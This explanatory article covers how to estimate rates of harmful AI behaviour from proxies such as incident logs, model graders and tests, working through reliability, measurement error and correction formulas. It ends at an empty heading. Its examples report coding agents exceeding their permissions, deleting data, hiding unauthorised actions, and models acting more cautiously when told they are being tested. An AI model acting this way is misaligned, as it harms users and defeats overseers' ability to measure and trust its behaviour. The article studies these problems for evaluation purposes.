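# Choosing and validating proxy measures of harmful AI behaviour

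## What is a proxy measure of harmful AI behaviour, and why is one needed?

A proxy measure is something observable that people count or score in place of a quantity they cannot observe directly. For example, a doctor who wants to know how much alcohol a patient drinks can ask the patient or test their blood. With artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity of interest is how often a system behaves harmfully, meaning that it acts in a way that causes harm or creates a serious risk of it. Developers want to know how often this happens before they release a model, and regulators and customers want to know afterwards. Nobody has this figure, so they use proxies such as incident reports, test scores and the verdicts of automated graders.

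Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating generative AI to measuring ideology or democracy, which social scientists have tried to do for more than fifty years. In both cases, the concepts are abstract, people disagree about what they mean, and researchers have to infer them from things they can observe.

### An invented coding agent

In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf. The agent does 1,000,000 tasks a month. In 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, it exceeds its permissions by changing a setting, opening a file or deleting something that the user did not authorise it to touch. The company does not know how often this happens and has to estimate it.

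### Why a direct count fails

The obvious way to measure harmful behaviour is to read what the agent did. But if an agent oversteps in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, someone who reads 500 tasks picked at random has a 61% chance of finding no overstep, and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one. Real rates are often lower. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used AI models as graders to label about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations as harmful or not. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the graders flagged forbidden content on self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 assistant turns, and forbidden sexual content in 110.2. Even a sample that large can miss rarer failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

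Even a low rate of harmful behaviour can produce many harmful events, because people send language models billions of queries a day (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that 0.076% contained exchanges that could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

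Some harmful behaviour also goes unnoticed. In tests with *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of about 7,400 cases, leading coding agents showed widespread hidden misbehaviour that went beyond failing the task. If an agent fixes a bug but breaks something else, the developer sees a working fix and has little reason to look further. *The Agent Knew* (2026) collects cases in which agents concealed unauthorised actions or failed to report them.

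Independent evaluators also cannot get the transcripts, which belong to the developers. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, point out that known cases of coding agents going beyond their mandate were found through developers' internal monitoring, which requires access to private traffic.

Even someone with every transcript would have to decide what to count as harmful behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list forbidden actions. Both the agent and anyone who later judges it therefore have to infer its permissions from context. If a user asks the invented agent to tidy up a project and it deletes an old branch of the code, reasonable engineers will disagree about whether it exceeded its permissions.

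Researchers who label such events often find it hard to judge their severity and cause. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled the same 100 episodes of friction between developers and coding agents. They agreed on how severe the damage was in 71% of cases and on the cause in 65%. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and marks the AI's causal role as debatable in 113. It reports real harm in 33% of the events in which the researchers judged that the agent itself acted, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are settled.

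### Tendency, act, harm and record

People tend to use the phrase "harmful behaviour" without distinguishing between a tendency, an act, the harm that follows and the record of it. A tendency is how likely a system is to do something in a given kind of situation. An act is a single instance of the system doing it. The harm is what somebody suffers as a result, and the record is whatever trace someone makes and keeps.

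Suppose the invented agent deletes a folder of backups it had no permission to touch. The developer restores the folder from a second copy in ten minutes and tells nobody. The only harm is the lost time, and the deletion doesn't appear in any incident log. A colleague uses the same agent all week and sees nothing of the kind, although the agent's tendency to delete files without permission is the same for both of them.

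An event can be on record without any documented harm, as two cases compared by Kumar and colleagues show. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions, so act, harm and record were all present. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the user. That event is also on record, but Kumar and colleagues class it as a demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer. A tally that counts each event once gives the deleted database and the successful experiment equal weight.

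Most AI misbehaviour causes little harm. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to a coding agent's actions. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was lost effort and trust, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. They warn against taking this as a sign of safety, because developers were there to catch the mistakes. An agent with the same tendency could do far more damage where nobody is watching.

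Harm can also occur without leaving a record. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a probable lower bound, because people who act on bad guidance may never come back to say so. Slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Even a harm that somebody notices may not reach a public database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters it must pass, from detection to the database's own rules on scope.

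An AI system's tendencies depend on the setting. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, the coding agent Claude Code went beyond its scope in 0.0% of test runs when the scenario contained a "consent declaration", and in 17.1% of matched runs without one. An agent's rate of overstepping therefore means little without a description of the circumstances.

### The main proxies

Five kinds of proxy recur in work on AI systems:

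- Self-reports are a system's own statements about what it has done, does or would do. When the invented agent finishes a task and lists the files it changed, that list is a self-report.
- Incident logs are collections of recorded harmful or nearly harmful events. A developer, an authority or the public may keep them. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public contributions, held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports.
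- Grader flags on real use come from a person or a model that reads transcripts of actual use and marks the harmful ones. The figures from Williams and colleagues and from Sharma and colleagues are of this kind, which means that they too are proxies.
- Test results show what a system does in situations that an evaluator has set up, usually before release.
- Surveys ask the people affected what happened to them. They can pick up events that nobody reported, provided that the respondents noticed and remember them.

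Each of these measures a different point in the chain. Tests probe the tendency under chosen conditions, and graders look for acts in transcripts. Self-reports and incident logs are records, and information can be lost before a record is made. Surveys come closest to the harm as people experience it, which matters most when those harmed have no other way to report it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, every incident reached the researchers through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included the child's own account.

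Most measurement effort has gone to the early part of the chain from model to harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for the ethical qualities of AI systems. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and 25% the interaction between users and output (some measures assess more than one). Many of the measures have no clear connection to where people experience harm.

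### The vocabulary of measurement

Suppose a man weighs himself every morning to find out whether he is getting fatter. His body fat is the construct, the quantity he wants to know, and his weight is the proxy. He could check the proxy against a criterion, a more trusted measure such as a hospital body scan.

If he steps on and off the scale several times, the readings vary by about 200 grams in either direction. This is random error, which averages out to zero over many repetitions. If the scale starts from 2 kilograms instead of zero, the readings are also 2 kilograms too high on average. This is systematic error, which pushes a measure in one direction, so averaging more readings does not remove it. Psychometricians call the average over endless independent repetitions the true score. The name can mislead, because the true score on this scale is itself 2 kilograms too high.

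Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. It depends on what is being measured as well as on the instrument. If a scale has a random error of 200 grams, its reliability is close to one for adults, whose weights differ by tens of kilograms. For kittens that weigh between 300 and 500 grams, most of the variation in its readings would come from that error.

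Validity is how far a measure supports a conclusion about the construct. Even a perfectly accurate scale is poor evidence about a man's body fat if he has taken up weightlifting. A measure is therefore valid only for a particular purpose, and Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who halves a model's toxicity score has not necessarily halved the harm the model does.

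For the invented agent, the construct is its tendency to exceed its permissions, and the proxy might be the number of tasks that a grader flags. The criterion could be the judgments of a panel of engineers who read the full logs of a sample of tasks. The company first has to decide what "exceeds its permissions" means. Wallach and colleagues separate this step, turning a broad idea into an explicit definition, from the later step of building an instrument to match it. Separating the steps helps people identify what they disagree about. An engineer who thinks that merely reading a password file should count is disputing the definition, which improving the grader won't settle. If a colleague thinks the grader misses such cases, that is a dispute about the instrument.

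The denominator is the number of occasions on which the behaviour could have occurred, and a count cannot be converted into a rate without it. An agent that oversteps a thousand times in 1,000,000 tasks is very different from one that oversteps a thousand times in 5,000. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns that its reports cannot establish how often a fault occurs, partly because events go unreported and partly because nobody knows how often people use the devices. NASA addressed this problem in a survey of pilots, described by the National Academies, by asking how many hours and flight legs they had flown as well as what had gone wrong, so that it could calculate rates.

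### Four uses of a measure

People use a measure for different purposes, and an error that makes it useless for one purpose may not matter for another. For example, if the invented agent's users report one overstep in twenty, the company's incident log will contain only 50 of the month's 1,000 events.

The log on its own is useless for estimating the level. It gives a rate of 0.005% when the true rate is 0.1%, so a company that had promised its customers a limit of 0.01% would wrongly believe it had stayed within that limit.

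Detecting a change is easier than measuring the true number of oversteps. Suppose the company updates the agent and the next month's log contains 25 events for the same number of tasks. If users still report one overstep in twenty, the behaviour has probably halved, even though both months' counts are far too low. But an update that made oversteps harder to notice could produce the same drop in the log.

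A proxy can rank systems reliably only if its error is similar across all of them, and it seldom is. A rival agent might do as many tasks and overstep only 500 times, but have users who report one case in five. Its log would hold 100 events, and the safer agent would look twice as bad. Public incident databases carry a similar risk because they draw on media coverage, which over-represents cases from large, English-speaking AI companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own 1,901 incidents.

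One genuine report can be enough to discover an unknown kind of harm, even without a rate or a denominator. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, generally advises against using voluntary reports from aviation staff to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards. Discovery does require a source that can capture problems nobody anticipated. Williams and colleagues describe a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A test for a fixed list of known faults would have missed it. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for risks that their designers had defined beforehand, and 2 test for wholly unforeseen ones.

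## What does random error do to a measure?

Random error can make identical systems look different and related measures look unrelated. If a company runs the same coding agent through the same safety test twice, it will often get two different scores. Psychologists had this problem with mental tests in the early twentieth century, and much of the mathematics they developed applies to AI systems.

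### Classical test theory

Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* traces classical test theory to three earlier achievements: the recognition that measurements contain errors, the idea of error as a random variable, and the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman combined these in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904). Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick later gave the theory its standard form in their textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968).

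The theory splits every observed score into two parts:

X = T + E

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and the error E on that occasion. Lord and Novick define the true score as the expected value of X, or its long-run average. It follows that the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores. The theory also assumes that the error in one measurement is unrelated to the error in another, and this can fail. If a faulty server cuts short every test run on a Tuesday, the errors in that day's scores will be correlated.

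Because T and E are unrelated, var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is var(T)/var(X). Suppose a company scores many coding agents from 0 to 100. The true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 64 and 16, so the reliability is 64/80, or 0.80.

The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the errors, here 4 points. Nobody can observe the errors directly, but the company can calculate it from the spread of observed scores and the reliability:

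standard error of measurement = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of an agent's repeat scores fall within 4 points of its true score. When the company compares two agents, both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be noise.

A test's true score can be wrong, like the reading on the scale that starts from 2 kilograms. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Such an agent would score 38% on every repetition, so its true score is 38% and its random error is zero, although it cannot book a flight. Similarly, Caban points out that graders can agree perfectly on transcripts from a badly simulated user, which makes their scores highly reliable measures of the wrong thing.

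### How error weakens a correlation

Suppose the company wants to know whether agents that do badly on its safety test also overstep more often in real use. It measures both for a number of agents and calculates the correlation, which is the covariance of the two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. The errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, so they add nothing to the covariance. But they do increase both standard deviations, which makes the correlation smaller. The standard deviation of the true scores equals that of the observed scores times the square root of the reliability, and substituting this for both measures gives the attenuation formula:

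observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.64, the company will observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.50 × 0.64), or about 0.34. The test then seems to account for 12% of the variation in real use instead of 36%, and the company may throw away a useful test. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only 0.57. This limit, often called a noise ceiling, also applies when researchers compare a model's self-reports with its behaviour.

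Spearman's correction inverts the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In his companion paper of the same year, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman wrote that the corrected correlation "alone is of real scientific significance".

The correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If the company wrongly estimates the test's reliability as 0.25 instead of 0.50, the corrected correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a number below one. With 30 agents, an observed correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.62. After correction, the interval runs from −0.04 to 1.10, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1.

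Early critics accepted the formula for purely accidental errors but doubted that errors in psychological measurement were purely accidental. According to Spearman (1910), they argued that practice and fatigue change a person between two tests, so the second test no longer measures the same thing as the first. AI systems can also change between tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared one online model's answers to a truthfulness benchmark with its answers from two months earlier. The answers differed on 33.6% of the questions, whereas ordinary repetition would have changed about 2.0%. Anyone who treated that difference as random error would underestimate the benchmark's reliability and then overcorrect.

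Whether to correct for noise depends on the purpose. The company cares about the real rate of overstepping, so it can reasonably correct for noise in the field data, which gives 0.34/√0.64, or 0.42. It should not correct for noise in the test if it plans to use the same noisy test to choose between agents.

### Longer tests

The obvious remedy for random error is to measure more. Spearman and Brown (1910) gave their names to the formula for how much this helps. If someone makes a test k times as long with comparable material, then:

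new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Making a test four times as long raises its reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. At a reliability of 0.50, true scores and errors have equal variance. Averaging four measurements leaves the true variance unchanged and cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the true variance is now 1/1.25, or 0.80, of the total. Further gains take much more lengthening: the test would have to be nine times its original length to reach 0.90, and nineteen times to reach 0.95.

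The benefit of repeating a measurement is easy to overestimate. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports safety scores from 0 to 100 for models with their safety training intact. A single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. The 0.9 figure understates the random error because the nine runs were among the ten. If the runs are independent, an average of nine would typically be about 3 points from the average of an unlimited number of runs. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point difference between two models, but it may not be enough for a 5-point difference.

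Adding material also helps only with error that varies across that material. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that splits the variation in scores by source, such as the task or the scaffold (the software around a model that turns it into an agent). Some agents do better with a particular scaffold, and running a thousand more tasks on the same scaffold would not remove that advantage. The effect can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the same questions on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with and without a scaffold that breaks a question into parts. With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

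### Rare acts

When the behaviour is rare, random error is large even in a big test. The invented coding agent oversteps in 0.1% of runs, so the company should expect 2 oversteps in 2,000 test runs. But the chance of seeing none is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%, and the chance of seeing 4 or more is about 14%. If the company repeats the test on the same agent, it will get a different count about 79% of the time.

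Finding no oversteps is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low. If the company sees none in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.15%, which is higher than the agent's actual rate. To support a promise to customers that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 runs without an overstep.

Comparing two agents is harder still. The rival agent from the previous section oversteps half as often, in 0.05% of tasks. If both agents do 2,000 runs, the safer one will show fewer oversteps only about 61% of the time. They will tie 21% of the time, and the safer agent will look worse the remaining 18%.

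The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many runs a reliable comparison would need. Suppose the company is comparing many agents whose true rates average 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.05%. In a test of 2,000 runs, the expected counts have a variance of 1 and chance adds a variance of 2, so the reliability is one third.

| Runs per agent | Expected oversteps at a rate of 0.1% | Typical error in the estimated rate | Reliability for comparing the agents |
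|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 71% | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 35% | 0.67 |
| 18,000 | 18 | 24% | 0.82 |
| 36,000 | 36 | 17% | 0.90 |

These figures assume that every run is independent, but evaluators often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. If an agent deletes files only in one kind of project, 2,000 runs spread over 100 scenarios provide much less information than 2,000 different scenarios would. Rerunning the same scenarios would make the estimate for those 100 more precise, but it wouldn't show how the agent behaves in others.

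### When the systems are alike

A test is less reliable when the systems it compares are more alike. In the earlier example, the agents' true scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and the reliability was 0.80. If the company now compares only the leading agents, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true-score variance falls to 4 while the error variance stays at 16, so the reliability drops to 0.20. The test is as precise as before, but most of the variation in the agents' scores is now noise.

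This is common in AI, because buyers and regulators mostly compare the latest models from a few developers. Gringras calculated how reliably an average over four safety benchmarks distinguishes six leading models. The reliability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. He concludes that a single composite score should not decide whether to deploy a model. With only six models, the interval is so wide that the average might be useless or quite good.

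In a study of this kind, error includes more than chance variation between runs. *AI Cartography* (2026) explains that what counts as error depends on the decision being made. If someone ranks models by their average over several benchmarks, anything that changes a model's rank from one benchmark to another is error, even if it would recur on every repetition. The same variation is part of the true score for someone who cares about only one of those benchmarks.

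A measure with low reliability can still estimate a rate well. If all the agents overstepped in exactly 0.1% of tasks, the reliability of any test would be zero, because there would be no true differences between agents to detect. A test of a million runs would still estimate the rate accurately. A company that wants to know whether it has kept a promise about the rate should look at the standard error, and one that wants to rank agents should look at the reliability.

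### Retesting and internal consistency

To estimate reliability, researchers need more than one measurement of the same thing. Thornberry and Krohn (2000), in *The Self-Report Method for Measuring Delinquency and Crime*, describe two classic approaches. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores on the same test given twice. Internal consistency is how strongly the items within one test correlate with each other, and researchers usually summarise it with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha.

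Internal consistency makes sense if all the items reflect one underlying quality. Thornberry and Krohn give the example of a questionnaire about attachment to parents, in which a teenager who thinks his mother is terrific will probably also say he respects her. They consider internal consistency a poor fit for lists of delinquent acts. A teenager who plays truant may not steal or vandalise anything, and because most of the acts are rare, most people will answer no to most questions.

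The same applies to a list of harmful acts by AI agents. Suppose a company checks agents for 30 unrelated acts, such as deleting backups, emailing customer data or switching off a log. If the average correlation between the acts is 0.02, alpha is only 0.38, even if every agent would get the same result on a second test. Rarity also limits the correlations. If one agent in 10 deletes backups and one in 100 emails customer data, the correlation between these acts can't exceed 0.30, even if every agent that emails data also deletes backups. A company that tried to raise alpha by dropping the acts that correlate poorly with the rest would stop checking for some kinds of harm.

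Retesting suits such a list better. Thornberry and Krohn recommend waiting one to four weeks before retesting people, because they may remember their first answers if retested sooner and forget the events if retested later. Surveys of delinquency have generally proved reliable by this test. A language model that starts each session without memory of earlier ones can be retested within minutes. Waiting longer mainly adds the risk that the developer has changed the model.

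Retesting with identical wording can also make a measure look more reliable than it is. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the sure payment that each model considered as good as the gamble. For Claude Opus 5, this value had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when the prompt stayed the same. Changing whether the gamble came before or after the sure payment shifted the value by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the payments together instead of separately shifted it by 1.46. The other three leading models hardly varied. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.

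According to Mikaelson and colleagues, newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. If every model does this, each will give highly repeatable answers, but the test will no longer distinguish between them. The researchers also caution that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

### How much safety results vary between runs

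Larsen (2025) measured this variation in *The Instability of Safety* by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperature settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. An AI grader labelled all 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

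For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the most common label among all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three responses pooled across temperatures, and to 97.8% with ten. Among the five responses at a given temperature, a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. These figures are somewhat inflated because the responses in each sample also helped determine the most common label.

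Requests about some topics were much less stable than requests about others. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. 89.3% of the requests about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. An average reliability for the whole benchmark would hide this difference.

Part of the variation comes from the grader. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five word-for-word identical responses at the lowest temperature. In 9 of these cases, the grader gave the five responses different labels. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated benchmarks on 16 online models and found that the choice of grader made a large difference. When the grader was a stable classifier, a typical model's results differed between repetitions on 2.8% of the items. On another benchmark, where the grader applied a threshold to a similarity score,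 they differed on 25%.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. This is sensible for finding the most common label, but when the concern is rare harm, it is often better to report how often the model complies. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, taking more samples only makes a majority label of "refusal" more likely, yet someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one other response. Larsen's data also support reporting the compliance rate. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one fully compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

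His models are small, and he leaves open whether larger ones are equally unstable.

### What item response theory adds

A simple pass rate gives every item the same weight, although some items distinguish between systems much better than others. Item response theory estimates the properties of each item along with those of each system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a version with two parameters per item:

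probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's level on the quality the test measures, such as strictness in refusing harmful requests. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a system passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of passing rises with θ around that point. If a is 2, a system's chance of passing is 12% one unit below the item's difficulty and 88% one unit above it.

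The information an item provides about a system is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of passing. For the item just described, this is 1.0 when the system's level matches the difficulty and 0.07 when it is two units away. Classical test theory usually gives one standard error for a whole test, but in item response theory, precision depends on the system's level. A test full of requests that almost every model refuses will therefore measure strict models poorly.

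Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this model to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, using responses from up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so a well-chosen short test can replace a long one. In an adaptive test, a program picks each new item to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. About ten items chosen this way estimated the full scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. The advantage fades as tests get longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

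The analysis also showed that the safety benchmarks measure more than one quality. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated levels, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused harmful requests well on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging such scores cancels out part of what they measure. The number of factors is less certain, because only 134 models had complete enough data for this analysis, and some of the statistical criteria favoured two.

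Estimates of item parameters also contain random error, particularly with so few models. When the researchers fitted the statistical model separately to two halves of their sample, the 25 items that discriminated best on one benchmark in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. The main analysis also used only one response per model and item, so it could not separate a model's stable tendency on an item from random variation in a single run.

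The method has a more basic limitation for rare harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all the models behaved alike, because such items cannot help to rank them. This would exclude a test of whether an agent deletes backups if no agent had done so yet, although the company would still want to know about the first one that did.

Item response theory can, however, flag suspicious results. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones produces an improbable pattern, even if its overall score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only in their weakest category of harm. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in only one category, but only 35% of those with extra caution throughout. A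 model that is more cautious on every item during a test looks much like one that is always cautious, and repeating the test will not distinguish them.

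## What does systematic error do to a measure?

More data cannot remove systematic error and can make a measure more misleading, because the random error shrinks and the wrong answer looks precise. The harm depends on the form of the systematic error and on what people use the measure for.

### Offsets, under-recording and unequal error

A constant offset adds the same amount to every reading, like the scale that starts from 2 kilograms. Suppose the company with the invented coding agent has a monitor that catches every overstep but also raises 500 false alarms a month, whatever the agent does. In a month with 1,000 oversteps, it counts 1,500. If an update halves the oversteps, the count drops to 1,000. The drop of 500 is correct, but the company thinks oversteps fell by a third when they fell by half. The offset doesn't change how agents rank, because it adds the same 500 to every agent's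 count.

Proportional under-recording multiplies the true number by a fraction, as in the log that receives one overstep in twenty. Percentage changes and rankings remain accurate as long as that fraction stays the same, but new kinds of overstep are easier to miss. If one happens ten times in a month, there is a 60% chance that nobody reports it.

Error can also differ between groups, such as systems, users or types of harm. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of victims to estimate that the police in England and Wales learned of 89.7% of motor vehicle thefts in 2018–19 but only 38.8% of violent crimes. Even if the police recorded every crime they learned of, their records would make vehicle theft look more common relative to violence than it is.

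A proxy's error can differ between groups even when the records are perfect. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, cite a model that predicted the cost of patients' medical care as a proxy for their medical need, and this choice led to racial disparities in access to health resources. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, even accurate cost figures will understate its need.

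| Type of error | Level | Change | Ranking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Wrong | Absolute change correct, percentage wrong | Correct | Little affected |
| Proportional under-recording | Wrong | Percentage correct, absolute change too small | Correct | Rare problems may go unrecorded |
| Error that differs between groups | Wrong | Wrong if the error shifts over time | Can reverse | Fails for harms that nobody records |

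### A reversed ranking

Suppose system A commits 1,000 violations in a month and its monitoring detects 90% of them, while system B commits 1,500 and its monitoring detects 50%. The recorded counts are 900 for A and 750 for B, so B looks safer although it commits 50% more violations. The ranking is reversed in this way whenever the ratio of the detection rates (here 90 to 50, or 1.8) is larger than the ratio of the true counts (here 1,500 to 1,000, or 1.5).

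A significance test would not reveal the problem. Random variation alone would give the difference between the two counts a standard deviation of about 41, so a gap of 150 looks too large to be due to chance. With ten times as much use, the gap would be 1,500 and the standard deviation about 128, so the wrong conclusion would look even more certain.

If B's developer raised its detection rate to 90%, its count would jump from 750 to 1,350 without any change in the system's behaviour.

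### From the true rate to the apparent rate

An automated grader makes errors in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. (Many papers use specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) The apparent rate is the share of all cases that it flags, rightly or wrongly:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

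Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the month's 1,000,000 tasks, 1,000 are oversteps, and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless tasks. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or 8.3%, are correct. The apparent rate of oversteps is 1.089%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

The grader is also poor at detecting change. If an update halved the number of oversteps, flags would fall by about 4%, from 10,890 to 10,445. A decrease in the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.955% would produce the same drop, even if the agent behaved as before.

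When violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity, because false positives can raise the measured rate to many times the true rate, while missed cases can lower it by at most 100%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give an example in which 0.1% of what users see violates a policy. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then makes about half of all flags false. If the sensitivity is 90%, the measured rate is 90% above the true rate.

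False positives and misses cancel out when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate). The grader overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above. For the company's grader, the point is 9.1%. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the point would be about 0.1%, and the grader would flag almost exactly 1,000 tasks. That total would be right, although about 100 of the flags would be false and the grader would miss about 100 oversteps.

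### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the coding agent, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.089% / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is exactly the true rate.

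The correction works this well only because the company used exactly the right error rates. Suppose the real false-positive rate is 0.9%, but the company still assumes 1%. The grader now flags 900 real oversteps and 8,991 harmless tasks, so the apparent rate is 0.989%. The corrected rate is (0.989% − 1%) / 0.89, or about −0.012%, which is equivalent to minus 122 oversteps. Replacing the negative number with zero would suggest that the agent never oversteps. If the real false-positive rate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. A mistake about the sensitivity has much less effect. If the company has the right false-positive rate but assumes a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.11%.

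The company could ask people to check how often the grader flags harmless tasks, but they would have to check about 190,000 harmless tasks to get the corrected rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. If they read 190,000 randomly chosen tasks instead, they would find about 190 oversteps and know the rate to within about 0.014 points, without any grader. When the human labels come from a random sample, the correction can only be more precise than a simple hand count if the grader's false-positive rate is lower than the true overstep rate.

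Dobi and colleagues reach a similar view from the formula for the variance of the corrected rate. When violations are rare, most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so they use most of their checking budget on harmless items. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but correct it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's disagreement with people is as large as the changes they want to detect. The coding agent's grader has a false-positive rate that is 92% of the measured rate, far above the first threshold, so the measured rate needs correcting.

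### How accurate are model graders?

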